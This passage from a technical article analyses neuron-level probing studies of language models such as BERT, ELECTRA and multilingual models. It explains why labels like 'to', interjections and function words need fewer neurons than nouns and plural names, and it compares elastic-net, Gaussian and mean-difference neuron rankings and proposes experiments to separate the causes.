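- On 1,400 tweets in four dialects, conjunctions and prepositions still had fewer neurons than nouns and adjectives, but the difference was less clear. Abdelali and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data.
- In a task where the probe identifies the dialect of each word, the label with the fewest neurons was "mixed". It isn't a class of function words, and it is far rarer in the data than the other labels.
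- Punctuation had substantially fewer neurons in multilingual BERT and ALBERT than in the other models, so a label's count can depend heavily on the model.

The Arabic ELECTRA model had the highest neuron counts for most labels. Its layers have 256 neurons each instead of 768, and Abdelali and colleagues suspect that this forces the information to spread over more neurons and layers. For the news corpus, they kept 5% of each model's neurons, a share chosen so that the average loss in accuracy across models was about one point. If ELECTRA has as many layers as the others, its 5% is only a third as many neurons. Since its labels also use more neurons each, they would share neurons much more than labels in the other models do. The 5% was also rather too small for ELECTRA, whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, while that of CAMeLBERT, one of the Arabic BERTs, fell only from 95.6% to 94.9%.

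A follow-up added two corpora of spoken dialects, Palestinian and Emirati. Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models*, again found few neurons for personal pronouns and many for past-tense verbs in every model. They kept these shares of the neurons for the five tasks:

| Task | Labels | Data | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 42 | 515,000 tokens | 5% |
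| Emirati | 169 | 15,225 sentences | 5% |
| Dialect identification | 8 | over 11,000 sentences | 7% |
| Palestinian | 260 | about 5,000 sentences | 10% |
| Tweets in four dialects | 22 | 1,400 tweets | 10% |

They attribute the 10% of neurons needed for Palestinian and for the tweets to more finely divided label sets. This can't be right for the tweets, which have only 22 labels, while the Emirati corpus has 169 and needed only 5%. The amount of data is a better explanation, because the two smallest corpora needed the largest shares of neurons. If it is correct, the size of a minimal set partly reflects how much text the probe had to learn from.

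The Arabic studies also looked at which labels share neurons. The overlap between the top neurons for determiners and those for nouns reached more than 47% in CAMeLBERT and about 54% in QARiB, another Arabic BERT. Both papers attribute the overlap to Arabic spelling, which attaches the definite article to the noun, so one written word often contains both. The few neurons found for determiners may therefore largely be noun neurons too. Overlaps were most common in the embedding layer and rarer in the middle layers.

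The neurons are distributed across layers differently than in the English results. In most of the Arabic models, the embedding layer and the last layer supply the most neurons for the news corpus. Noun neurons are more common in the embedding layer and verb neurons in the last layers. ALBERT is the exception, with almost none from the embedding layer, perhaps because it reuses the same weights in every layer and builds its embeddings differently.

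### German and French

Durrani and colleagues (2023) compared English, German and French by probing two multilingual models. They converted the part-of-speech tags to a common set. The distribution of neurons across tags was much the same in all three languages, with few for determiners and conjunctions and many for nouns and verbs.

The languages differed on a second task, in which the probe sees two words and predicts the grammatical relation between them, such as subject or object. German had significantly higher neuron counts than English and French. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to German's more complex word order, including verbs whose two parts can appear in different places in a sentence. German also forms new compounds freely, and its count for the compound relation was much higher.

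Some of the difference may again be due to arithmetic. The researchers kept 15% of the neurons for each language, but the German data had 35 relation labels, the French 40 and the English 49. If labels shared no neurons, each German label would get 40% more neurons on average than each English one, even if the model handled the two languages in the same way.

### Models since 2024

All the pretrained models in these studies date from 2018 to 2021 and are small by current standards. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the neuron count for each label in models released from 2024 to 2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in them.

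The closest work on a newer model uses a different method. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each. They gave it unfinished sentences, estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting the next word, and grouped the results by whether that word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. In each layer, they kept the 100 neurons that most often ranked among the top contributors for each category, then removed any neurons with no statistical link to the categories.

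Saki Norouzi and colleagues found such neurons in every layer. But they started with the same number of neurons for each category, so they couldn't tell whether one category relies on fewer neurons than another. They also left out function words and interjections, the labels with the lowest counts in the older models.

Two studies from 2026 each supply part of what is missing. Wang and colleagues selected small sets of neurons in recent models, but for grammaticality as a whole rather than for individual tags. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* reports a count for each part of speech, but of sparse autoencoder latents rather than the model's own neurons.

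## Why can function words and interjections need fewer neurons than nouns and names?

A label could need few neurons because it covers few word forms, its words are unambiguous, its words resemble each other and not those of other labels, or it is rare in the probe's training text. These properties often occur together. For example, "to" has only one form and, in the Penn scheme, only one label, so a low count for TO fits the first two explanations equally well. Comparing several labels helps to separate the explanations.

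Packt, a publisher of programming books, gives label counts for the Penn Treebank sample included with NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. The sample has about 94,000 words and punctuation marks.

| Label | Tokens | Share of tokens | Word forms | Neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TO | 2,179 | 2.3% | 1 | low |
| UH (interjection) | 3 | 0.003% | at most 3 | low |
| NNPS (plural proper noun) | 244 | 0.26% | at most 244 | high |
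| NN (singular common noun) | 13,166 | 14% | open-ended | high |

The limits for UH and NNPS follow from the token counts, since three tokens can't have more than three forms. Three tokens are too few to estimate UH's share exactly, but it is clearly very rare in this kind of text. Thompson and Ambati (2014), in *Lab 4*, place it among the five rarest of 45 labels, along with symbols, foreign words, list markers and possessive wh-pronouns such as "whose".

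### Few word forms

Most entries in the Penn Treebank tag list name a category, such as "Modal" or "Determiner", but the entry for TO is just the word "to". A probe can predict this label correctly from a few neurons that respond to that word, even if the model has no neurons for prepositions or infinitives.

Some neurons respond to particular words. In the translation model that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the ten words that most strongly activate one neuron include "no", "not", "nothing", "nor" and "neither". The Penn scheme labels "no" a determiner, "not" an adverb and "nothing" a noun, so the neuron doesn't match any single part of speech. A probe can still use it to recognise some of these words.

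A simple model shows why one word might take fewer neurons than many. Suppose that each word moves a neuron's activation away from its overall mean by a random amount, typically of size σ. A label with one word keeps the whole shift. If a label has V equally common words, their shifts partly cancel out, and the average is typically

σ / √V

With 100 words, the average shift is a tenth as large. The probe can compensate for weak signals by combining many neurons. If their noise is independent, k neurons separate the label √k times as well as one, so signals a tenth as strong require 100 times as many neurons. Real labels are less extreme because their words have something in common, and a neuron that responds to the common property keeps its full shift. But the model predicts low neuron counts for determiners, wh-adverbs, months and personal pronouns, and the measured counts were low for all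 of them.

Numbers are harder to explain this way, because they needed few neurons in the 2023 study even though new numbers can always appear. In the translation model, the ten words that most strongly activate one neuron are all two-digit numerals, such as "50", "10" and "61", so these forms may be nearly interchangeable to the model. The number of neurons needed therefore seems to depend more on how much the words differ than on how many there are. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* similarly interprets its own counts mainly as a measure of lexical variability.

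Interjections fit this explanation only in some texts. The GUM corpus, which includes conversation, has 170 interjection forms, while the Wall Street Journal sample has at most three. In news text, the interjection tag (UH) has few forms because it has few tokens, so either could explain its low neuron count.

### Little ambiguity

Durrani and colleagues instead suggest that the labels with few neurons cover "functional or unambiguous words" that a model can identify without using the context. This explanation fits TO, because the tagging guidelines make the word "to" unambiguous, but it fits the other labels less well.

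Interjections include "well", "like" and "God", which all have other uses. The semantic label for equating (EQA) also had a low count, but its typical word, "as", means something different in "as a doctor" than in "as tall as you". Function words can be very ambiguous too. Particles (RP) are words such as "up" in "give up" and "out" in "find out". Toutanova and Manning report in *Enriching the Knowledge Sources Used in a Maximum Entropy Part-of-Speech Tagger* that their baseline tagger labelled only 41.5% of particles correctly, mistaking 65 for prepositions and 39 for adverbs. A name like "Carolinas" hardly needs any context, yet the label for plural proper nouns (NNPS) has a high count.

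The explanation also overlooks that a word can be harder for the language model to process without being harder for the probe to classify. BERT's later layers already include information from the rest of the sentence. If one neuron in a late layer distinguished "well" the interjection from "well" the adverb, the probe could use that neuron. Ambiguity would raise the number of neurons needed only if the model spread the distinction over many of them, and Durrani and colleagues don't show that it does.

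The TO tag would be a good test of the ambiguity explanation. According to Universal Dependencies, older treebanks use the tag even when "to" is a preposition. A researcher could train one probe with that convention and another with TO reserved for the infinitive marker, using the same sentences and activations. Both probes would have to recognise the word "to", but only the second would have to distinguish "wants to move" from "moved to the Carolinas". If the second probe needed many more neurons, that would support the explanation.

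### Variety and close rivals

Plural names (NNPS) can be hard to distinguish from singular names (NNP) and from plural common nouns (NNS). In 2000, Toutanova and Manning published results for a tagger trained on about a million words from the Wall Street Journal. It labelled 96.72% of the test words correctly, but only 41.1% of the plural proper nouns.

The tagger mislabelled 142 plural names (NNPS), 110 of them as singular (NNP). It also labelled 132 singular names as plural, so fewer than half of the words it labelled NNPS were plural names. Only 23 of the 142 errors involved words missing from the training text, so unfamiliar names were not the main problem. Some errors may come from the annotation, which is hard to keep consistent for names such as "General Motors", where a plural word is part of a single company's name. BERT's probe has to separate the same labels, and its overall accuracy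 is slightly lower than this tagger's.

But similar labels alone don't explain why a probe needs several dozen neurons. Suppose a model had one neuron that was active for names and another for plurals. The first would separate NNPS from NNS, and the second would separate NNPS from NNP, so a linear probe would need only those two. It needs many more only if the model spreads "name" or "plural" over many neurons. This is plausible for names, since a place, a sports team and a political party may have little in common inside the model.

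Singular common nouns (NN) support this view. The tagger got 96.5% of them right, so they are much easier to identify than plural names, but they also have a high neuron count. Nouns are extremely varied, which explains the high count better than confusion with other labels does.

Particles (RP) and plural names (NNPS) would make a useful comparison. The NLTK sample has 216 particles and 244 plural names, and the tagger was about equally accurate on both. The main difference is that plural names take many more word forms. If the probe uses far fewer neurons for RP, the variety of word forms would explain the gap more easily than rarity or competition from similar labels. Durrani and colleagues don't discuss RP in their text, but their charts cover every part-of-speech label.

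### Rarity

The L1 penalty can keep a rare label's weights at zero even when a neuron is informative. The effect is easiest to calculate at the start of training. Assume that:

- the probe minimises the average loss per token plus the penalties;
- all its weights start at zero;
- each label also has an intercept, a constant that the probe adds to the label's score and that the penalties ignore;
- the intercepts match the label frequencies.

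At this point, the probe gives every token probability p_t for label t, where p_t is the label's share of all tokens. Let m_j be neuron j's average activation over all tokens, and m_tj its average over the tokens with label t.

Now raise the weight from neuron j to label t by a tiny amount, ε. For a token with activation z_j, this changes the loss by

- ε × p_t × z_j if the token has another label
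- ε × (p_t − 1) × z_j if the token has label t

The term ε × p_t × z_j applies to every token, so its average is ε × p_t × m_j. The extra −ε × z_j applies only to tokens with label t. They make up a share p_t of all tokens and have an average activation of m_tj, so this part averages −ε × p_t × m_tj. The total change in the average loss is

−ε × p_t × (m_tj − m_j)

The loss falls if the neuron is more active than usual on the label's tokens. (If it is less active, lowering the weight works instead.) Meanwhile, the L1 penalty rises by λ₁ × ε. The L2 penalty rises only by λ₂ × ε², which is negligible when ε is tiny. The weight therefore leaves zero only if

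p_t × |m_tj − m_j| > λ₁

BERT's part-of-speech probe uses a penalty of 0.001. If a neuron's mean shifts by 0.5 on a label that covers 10% of tokens, the left side is 0.05, which exceeds the penalty, so the weight becomes nonzero. If the label covers 0.01% of tokens, the left side is 0.00005 and the weight stays at zero, even though the neuron is just as informative.

With the frequencies from the NLTK sample, a neuron needs at least these mean shifts:

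| Label | Smallest mean shift |
|---|---|
| NN | 0.007 |
| TO | 0.04 |
| NNPS | 0.39 |
| UH | 31 |

The shift required for UH is far larger than most of BERT's activations.

All of this depends on averaging the loss over tokens, but Durrani and colleagues write the loss as a sum over words. With a sum, the number of tokens with the label would replace p_t, and even UH would easily pass. However, an earlier experiment suggests that the code does average. When Dalvi and colleagues set the L1 penalty to 0.1, the probe's accuracy fell to 14.30%, whatever the L2 penalty. A probe with all its weights close to zero would get about the same accuracy, because it would always choose the most common label. A penalty of 0.1 could hardly have had this effect on a loss summed over many thousands of words. At 0.01, the accuracy was about 48%, which would make sense if only the more common labels kept useful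 weights.

The inequality decides which weights leave zero first, but not the final count. TO and NN both pass it easily, and one ends up with a low count and the other with a high one. As training goes on, the pull on a weight comes from the probe's remaining errors:

average of (probability of label t − y_t) × z_j

Here y_t is 1 for tokens with label t and 0 for all others. A weight at zero stays at zero if the absolute value of this average is below λ₁. Once a few neurons have separated "to" from all other words, the errors for TO almost disappear and the probe needs no more neurons. Nouns are harder to separate, so their errors last longer and can lead the probe to use more neurons.

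A label's rarity can even raise its neuron count. NeuroX usually leaves useless weights tiny instead of exactly zero. If no neuron stood out for a label, its weights might all be tiny and about equal, and it would take about a quarter of BERT's 9,984 neurons to reach 25% of the weight mass. The low count for interjections (UH) therefore suggests that a few of their weights did stand out. This may be because the probe trains in batches of 512 words. At the frequency in the sample, an interjection would appear about once in 60 batches. It would make up 0.2% of the words in that batch, enough to move the weights of neurons that are unusually active on it. A few neurons could then dominate the count because they respond strongly to a handful of tokens, without representing interjections in general.

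I-PRT in chunking may also need few neurons because it is rare. The label occurs only in particle chunks of at least two words, and English particles are nearly always single words.

The best evidence for a rarity effect comes from Arabic dialect identification, where the label "mixed" took the fewest neurons. Abdelali and colleagues attribute this to the label's rarity. Neither of the first two explanations would predict this result, because "mixed" has no fixed list of words and separating Modern Standard Arabic from Egyptian dialect depends heavily on context. In one of their examples, a word means "need" in Modern Standard Arabic and "thing" in Egyptian, so its form alone doesn't show which variety it belongs to.

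Rarity alone can't explain the counts in English, because TO is nearly nine times as common as NNPS and needs fewer neurons. The counts probably have different causes for different labels. TO has only one word form, which is enough to explain its low count, while UH may be low mainly because it is rare in news text. The variety of words in NNPS and NN seems the most likely reason for their high counts.

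Balanced class weights remove frequency from the inequality. They make each token of a rare label count for more, so that all labels have the same total influence on the loss. With T labels, the condition becomes

|m_tj − m̄_j| / T > λ₁

where m̄_j is the average of the neuron's means for the different labels. For 44 labels and a shift of 0.5, the left side is 0.011 for every label, well above 0.001. However, balancing doesn't provide any new examples. If a probe has only three interjections to learn from, many of BERT's 9,984 neurons will separate them from other words by chance.

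### Why selectivity doesn't settle the matter

If few word forms explain the low counts, the probe may simply be memorising words. Control tasks, with their random labels, are meant to detect this. The rise in selectivity that Durrani and colleagues found when they retrained BERT's part-of-speech probe on the selected neurons also appeared in the other three models:

| Model | All neurons | Selected neurons |
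|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.45 | 31.68 |
| XLNet | 23.49 | 31.82 |
| T-ELMo | 22.65 | 37.31 |
| ELMo | 19.82 | 38.51 |

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a probe's accuracy on random labels, which indicates how much it could still memorise. With only the selected neurons, the probes got 58% to 65% of the random labels right. BERT's semantic probe got 86% right when it had all the neurons.

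These figures are averages over all labels. Let a_t be the probe's accuracy on the tokens with label t in the real task, and c_t its accuracy on the same tokens in the control task. Then

selectivity = sum over all labels of p_t × (a_t − c_t)

UH makes up 0.003% of the tokens, so it can't change the total by more than 0.003 points. Even NNPS can change it by only 0.26 points. A probe could memorise every interjection and every plural name, and the selectivity for the whole task would barely change.

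The tag TO is common enough to affect selectivity, but it adds nothing to it, because the control task gives "to" one random label and a probe that recognises the word can be right every time in both tasks. The same may be true of most function words. Determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, personal pronouns, modal verbs and "to" make up about 27% of the NLTK sample. If the probe identified all of them from memory, the other 73% of tokens could still produce a selectivity of 31.68.

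Durrani and colleagues could have reported a_t − c_t for each label to show where the probe does better than memorising. But for a label with only one word, the difference would be close to zero even if the probe worked properly, because there is nothing to learn beyond the word.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these explanations, a researcher could give every label the same number of tokens and word types, then test the probe on words it has not seen. The text would have to include conversation, because news has too few interjections. Modal verbs would be a good closed class to use. The University of Arizona lists 15 forms, such as "can", "must" and "would", which is enough to hold some back for testing.

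The researcher would draw 12 word types for each label and 20 tokens of each type, giving 240 tokens per label. The labels could be modal verbs, interjections, common nouns, adjectives and plural names. The 12 nouns drawn might be unusual, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with many different draws. Standardising the activations and using the same penalties throughout would rule out two other causes of different counts. The count could be the smallest number of neurons that reaches a fixed F1 score for each label, as in the method of Gurnee and colleagues.

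Changing one thing at a time would show which explanation is right:

| Change to the data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Equal tokens per label, but the natural number of word types | If the gap between labels closes, rarity caused it |
| Equal tokens and equal word types | If the gap closes only now, the number of word forms caused it |
| Only words that always have the same label | If the gap closes, ambiguity caused it |
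| No singular names or plural common nouns | If the count for NNPS falls, its close rivals had raised it |

Another useful test would be to create more single-word labels like TO. Common nouns could be reduced to "company" and plural names to "States", as in "United States", each with the same number of tokens as "to". If all three labels needed a similar number of neurons, being a function word would not explain the low count for TO.

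The next step is to hold out word types. For example, the probe could be trained on nine modal verb forms, including "can", "could" and "may", and tested on "must", "should" and "would". If a small set of neurons were enough to classify the new words as modals, those neurons would carry information about the category. If the set worked only for the nine training forms, the low count would come from neurons that detect particular words. This test won't work for TO, because holding out its only word leaves nothing to train on.

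A researcher could get a baseline by putting 12 unrelated words, such as "company", "red" and "must", under a made-up label. The probe could memorise the words it had seen, but it could recognise held-out words from the group only by chance. The number of neurons it used would therefore be the number needed to recognise 12 arbitrary words. If modal verbs needed just as many, their low count would not be evidence that the model represents them as a group.

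Even in this experiment, the labels would still differ in how often their words appeared in BERT's pretraining data. "Must" appeared far more often than most names, and BERT may represent common words differently. Choosing words that are about equally frequent in general text would reduce this problem for nouns, adjectives and the more common interjections. Matching modal verbs with plural names would be much harder, since few names are as common as "must".

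## Do other rankings and probes give the same counts?

With other methods, a few dozen neurons can also be enough to predict a grammatical property, and some of these methods select many of the same neurons as the elastic net. These results don't show whether function words need fewer neurons than nouns, because the main comparisons either left out most function words or fixed the number of neurons in advance.

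### Why nobody can find the best set

Ideally, a count would be the size of the smallest set of neurons that predicts a label well. For a given size k, this means finding

C* = the set C of k neurons with the highest Σ log P(correct label | h_C)

Here h_C stands for the activations of the neurons in C, and the sum runs over words that weren't in the probe's training data. One layer of BERT has 768 neurons, which form 294,528 pairs and about 10⁷⁹ sets of 50. The search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

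Gurnee and colleagues' proof of optimality for small k covers only the neurons whose average activation differs most between words with and without the property, because they discard the other neurons first to save time.

Building the set greedily takes less computation. The researcher tests every neuron alone and keeps the best one, then tests each remaining neuron together with it and keeps the best pair, and so on. Reaching 50 neurons takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 tests, which is still a lot if each test requires training a new probe.

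A greedy search can also miss the best set. Suppose that:

- neuron 1 carries the signal plus a lot of noise;
- neuron 2 carries only that same noise;
- neuron 3 carries the signal plus a little noise of its own.

Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives the signal exactly, so they are the best pair. But the search starts with neuron 3, the best single neuron, and can't remove it later.

The elastic net avoids the search by training one probe and ranking neurons by their weights. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected that this was less reliable than testing how well each set of neurons predicts the label, because a neuron's weight also depends on the penalties, how much the neuron varies and which other neurons it is correlated with.

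### A probe that works for any set

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made the greedy search affordable with a probe that needs training only once. It predicts the value of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present for tense. For each value v, it fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations of the words with that value. The curve has a mean μ_v for every neuron and a covariance matrix Σ_v, which describes how the neurons vary together. The probability of a value is then

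P(v | h_C) = P(v) × N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C) / Σ_u P(u) × N(h_C; μ_u,C, Σ_u,C)

N is the height of the Gaussian at the word's activations, P(v) is the frequency of value v, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values u of the attribute. Deleting a neuron's mean and its row and column in each covariance matrix removes it from the probe and leaves the correct Gaussian for the remaining neurons.

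For example, suppose a neuron averages 1 on past-tense verbs and −1 on present-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the tenses are equally common. At an activation of 0.5, the past-tense curve is about 2.7 times as high as the present-tense curve, so the probe gives the past tense a probability of 73%.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to Universal Dependencies corpora in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of a multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word form the same vector in every sentence. For each attribute, they fitted the probe on one part of the data, chose up to 50 neurons on a second and measured the result on a third.

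Their main measure was normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a label's value that the probe removes. They preferred it to accuracy because accuracy can mislead. In Latin, for example, the probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value gave about the same accuracy, and the normalised mutual information was close to zero.

On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough for an attribute, compared with about 10 fastText dimensions. With two dimensions, fastText reached 0.306 on the information measure, around twice as much as BERT, but with 50 it led by only 0.053. Some attributes needed very few neurons in BERT too. For example, two neurons largely separated the English past tense from the present.

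The figure of 35 isn't comparable with the elastic net's count for a label. It is roughly the number of neurons beyond which adding more helps little, while the elastic net's count is based on a share of the weight mass. The figure also covers all the values of an attribute together, and the probe's data includes only words that have the attribute. For tense, the task is therefore to tell past from present among verbs, which is different from finding past-tense verbs among all the words in a text.

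The study also cannot confirm the pattern for function words, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped every value with fewer than 100 word types in any part of the data. They might not have been able to model those values accurately. They say this removed constructions that mostly involve function words. For example, it removed definiteness from the Portuguese data, because only articles mark it in Portuguese. A label like TO, which has one word type, could not have met the limit. Some function words remained in the data, but only as examples of larger categories.

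Activations aren't always Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese but aren't jointly Gaussian, and their probe didn't favour this pair. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a single neuron's activations look roughly Gaussian for each concept. That supports the first step of the greedy search, but the later steps need groups of neurons to be jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger condition.

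### Training on random sets

A linear probe trained on all the neurons at once performs poorly when a researcher masks most of them, because its weights were tuned to work together. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, trained a linear probe to expect missing neurons. It treats the set C as an unknown (a "latent variable") and averages over all the possibilities:

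P(v | h) = Σ_C P(C) × P(v | h_C)

The sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so training approximates it by drawing five random sets of neurons at a time. It zeroes out the neurons outside each set and adjusts the weights to predict well from those that remain. In one version, the method decides at random, independently for each neuron, whether to include it. In the other, it first draws the size of the set and then its members.

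Stańczak and colleagues tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute, across six languages. To compare the probes without favouring any ranking, they gave all of them the same random sets of neurons from multilingual BERT. These are the average accuracies:

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 neurons | 250 neurons | 500 neurons | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on all neurons | 51% | 59% | 77% | 88% | 95% |
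| Gaussian | 69% | 80% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Linear, trained on random sets (size drawn first) | 66% | 73% | 86% | 92% | 93% |

Reaching 80% accuracy takes about 50 random neurons with the Gaussian probe but more than 250 with the ordinary linear probe. The language model and the neurons are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probe.

The Gaussian probe was often right, but when it was wrong it could be extremely confident. Its average information score was −1.20 with 50 random neurons and −413.80 with 500. A negative score means that its probabilities were worse than using the frequency of each value. The probe trained on random sets scored 0.18 with 50 neurons and 0.69 with 500.

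Even that probe loses accuracy by using the same weights for every set of neurons. For six attributes, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe on each random set, which took hours per attribute instead of minutes. With 50 neurons, the new probes were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the shared one. A probe with shared weights will therefore tend to overestimate how many neurons a label needs.

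The study also found that gender information was spread over more neurons in Russian and Polish, which have three genders in this data, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. As with the elastic net, the number of neurons depends partly on how many categories the probe separates. None of the 29 combinations involves parts of speech, so this study can't test the pattern for function words either.

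### A ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a ranking that needs no probe. For each label z, they average the activations of all words with that label to get a mean q_j(z) for neuron j. The neuron's score adds up the differences between labels:

r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|, over all pairs of labels z and z′

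With two labels, this is the distance between their means. The ranking is quick to compute and has no penalties to tune, but it scores each neuron separately and doesn't account for noise. In the three-neuron example, it would rank neurons 1 and 3 equally, although neuron 1 is much noisier, and would put neuron 2 last. It also favours neurons with large activations unless the researcher standardises the activations first.

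The mean difference also ranks duplicate neurons equally, and the elastic net similarly spreads weight across them. But a greedy search picks one duplicate, and adding the others doesn't improve the probe.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons and measuring the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov's first criticism is that this accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. A good ranking tested with a weak classifier can therefore score lower than a bad ranking tested with a strong one.

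To separate the two, they paired each of two classifiers, linear and Gaussian, with seven rankings: linear, Gaussian, mean-difference, the reverse of each, and a random one. They tested all 14 pairs on multilingual BERT in 156 settings, each a combination of a language, an attribute and one of three layers. The data covered nine languages and 13 attributes, including part of speech.

Antverg and Belinkov changed the elastic net's ranking slightly, ordering neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels. They did this because the original ranking merges the labels' lists and gives every label the same number of places. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places go to five neurons from each, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones.

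The settings fell into three patterns:

- In almost half of them, every ranking beat the random one, which in turn beat every reversed ranking.
- In some others, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own ranking.
- In the rest, the linear classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian classifier with its own, which sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label.

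In the second and third patterns, testing each method's classifier only with its own ranking would have wrongly suggested that the more accurate method had the better ranking. Its classifier was more accurate even with deliberately bad neurons.

The Gaussian classifier probably owes some of its success to memorising. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its selectivity was lower than the linear classifier's in every setting, so it was relatively good at learning random labels. It also has more parameters for memorising them. With 50 neurons, it has 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances for each label, while the linear classifier has 50 weights for each label.

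Most of the part-of-speech settings followed the second pattern, where the Gaussian classifier does better. Antverg and Belinkov explain this by the large share of function words, whose labels a probe can learn by memorizing a short list. A Gaussian probe suits such labels if tokens of the same word have similar activations, because a label with few words could then have a narrow bell curve. Suppose two labels both average 0 on a neuron, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 1 for the other. At an activation of 0, the narrow curve is ten times as high, so if the labels are equally common, the Gaussian probe gives the label with the narrow curve a probability of 91%. An ordinary linear probe can't separate these labels using this neuron alone, and the mean-difference ranking would put the neuron last.

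However, Antverg and Belinkov also removed labels with fewer than 100 word types, which they say mostly removes function words and makes memorising harder. Function words therefore probably don't explain much of the part-of-speech result, at least in English, where most closed classes have fewer than 100 members. Frequent words in the open classes may explain part of it.

In the same comparison, the linear classifier was more accurate with small sets of neurons when it used the Gaussian ranking instead of its own. Its own ranking became the better one as the sets grew. Small sets matter most for labels with low counts, so a better ranking might lower those counts further.

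### How far the rankings agree

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six rankings by how much they agreed, reasoning that a neuron is more likely to matter if several methods find it. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each part-of-speech, semantic and chunking label in BERT, RoBERTa and a multilingual version of RoBERTa, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

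To score a method, they combined the other methods' rankings into one list and divided the number of top neurons that the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. If two lists of 30 share 20 neurons, they contain 40 different neurons in all, and the score is 0.5. The table gives the scores for part-of-speech labels in BERT, along with the accuracy of a new linear probe trained on each method's top neurons. (Fan and colleagues don't give accuracies for the elastic net and the Gaussian method.)

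| Ranking | Agreement | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.532 | 92% | 96% |
| Elastic net | 0.514 | – | – |
| L1 penalty only | 0.473 | 93% | 96% |
| Activation overlap | 0.365 | 91% | 95% |
| L2 penalty only | 0.362 | 95% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 0.169 | – | – |
| Random | 0.021 | 81% | 92% |

Activation overlap measures how often a neuron is highly active on words that have the label. The L2 ranking has the highest accuracy but one of the lowest agreement scores, so a researcher would choose a different ranking depending on which of these two measures they used. Fan and colleagues distrust accuracy here, partly because a linear probe may favour rankings that came from linear probes.

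In pairwise comparisons, the mean difference and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, while random lists shared less than 3% with the others. The Gaussian ranking didn't overlap much with any other method.

The 66% is less independent than it looks. With two equally common labels, a neuron's overall average lies halfway between its averages for the two labels. If those averages differ by D, the condition for a weight to leave zero at the start of training becomes

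½ × D/2 > λ₁, or D > 4λ₁

Fan and colleagues used an L1 penalty of 0.01, so D has to exceed 0.04. The elastic net therefore first gives weight to the neurons with the largest mean differences, and the rankings diverge only as training accounts for the neurons' combined effects. This assumes, as before, that the probe averages the loss over words.

The vote has a similar problem, since three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can skew a consensus, and that a method would get a low score if it found a different but equally good set of neurons. The agreement also depends on the layer. In BERT, the elastic net's score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, which they attribute to strongly correlated neurons in the last layer. The mean difference's score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

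Fan and colleagues compared which neurons matter for each label, not how many it needs. They took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for every label and averaged the results, so the counts were the same for all labels by design. They also dropped labels with fewer than 200 examples, which probably excluded interjections.

More recent work by Saki Norouzi and colleagues left out function words. As of December 2026, no study appears to have compared neuron counts for function words and nouns across several rankings.

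### Many different sets can do the job

Two rankings can disagree without either being wrong, because different sets of neurons can carry the same information. In the translation model that Dalvi and colleagues studied, a new probe for English parts of speech reached 80.6% accuracy with only the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons. Accuracy was 87.2% with the bottom 20%, not far below the 91.2% with the top 20%.

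Redundancy varies between networks. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the same test on a recurrent language model, the top 10% of neurons reached 85.8% and the bottom 10% only 62.4%. For German parts of speech, the top 10% reached 87.2% and the bottom 10% only 41.7%. The translation model may spread information more widely, but Dalvi and colleagues note that the difference could also arise because it processed sentences in both directions, while the language model processed them in only one.

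Masking neurons without retraining the probe gives a different impression. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero:

| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.04% | 90.16% | 28.45% | 16.86% |
| Semantic tagging | 92.09% | 84.32% | 64.28% | 59.02% |
| Chunking | 95.01% | 89.01% | 75.83% | 66.82% |
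| Supertagging | 92.16% | 75.13% | 71.11% | 59.13% |

In supertagging, a random fifth of the neurons did almost as well as the top fifth. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex tasks is more distributed and therefore redundant. The L1 penalty could also contribute, because a weaker penalty lets a probe use more neurons, and the penalty for supertagging was only a hundredth of the one for part-of-speech tagging. But this can't be the whole explanation, since semantic tagging had the same penalty as part-of-speech tagging and still kept 64.28% with random neurons.

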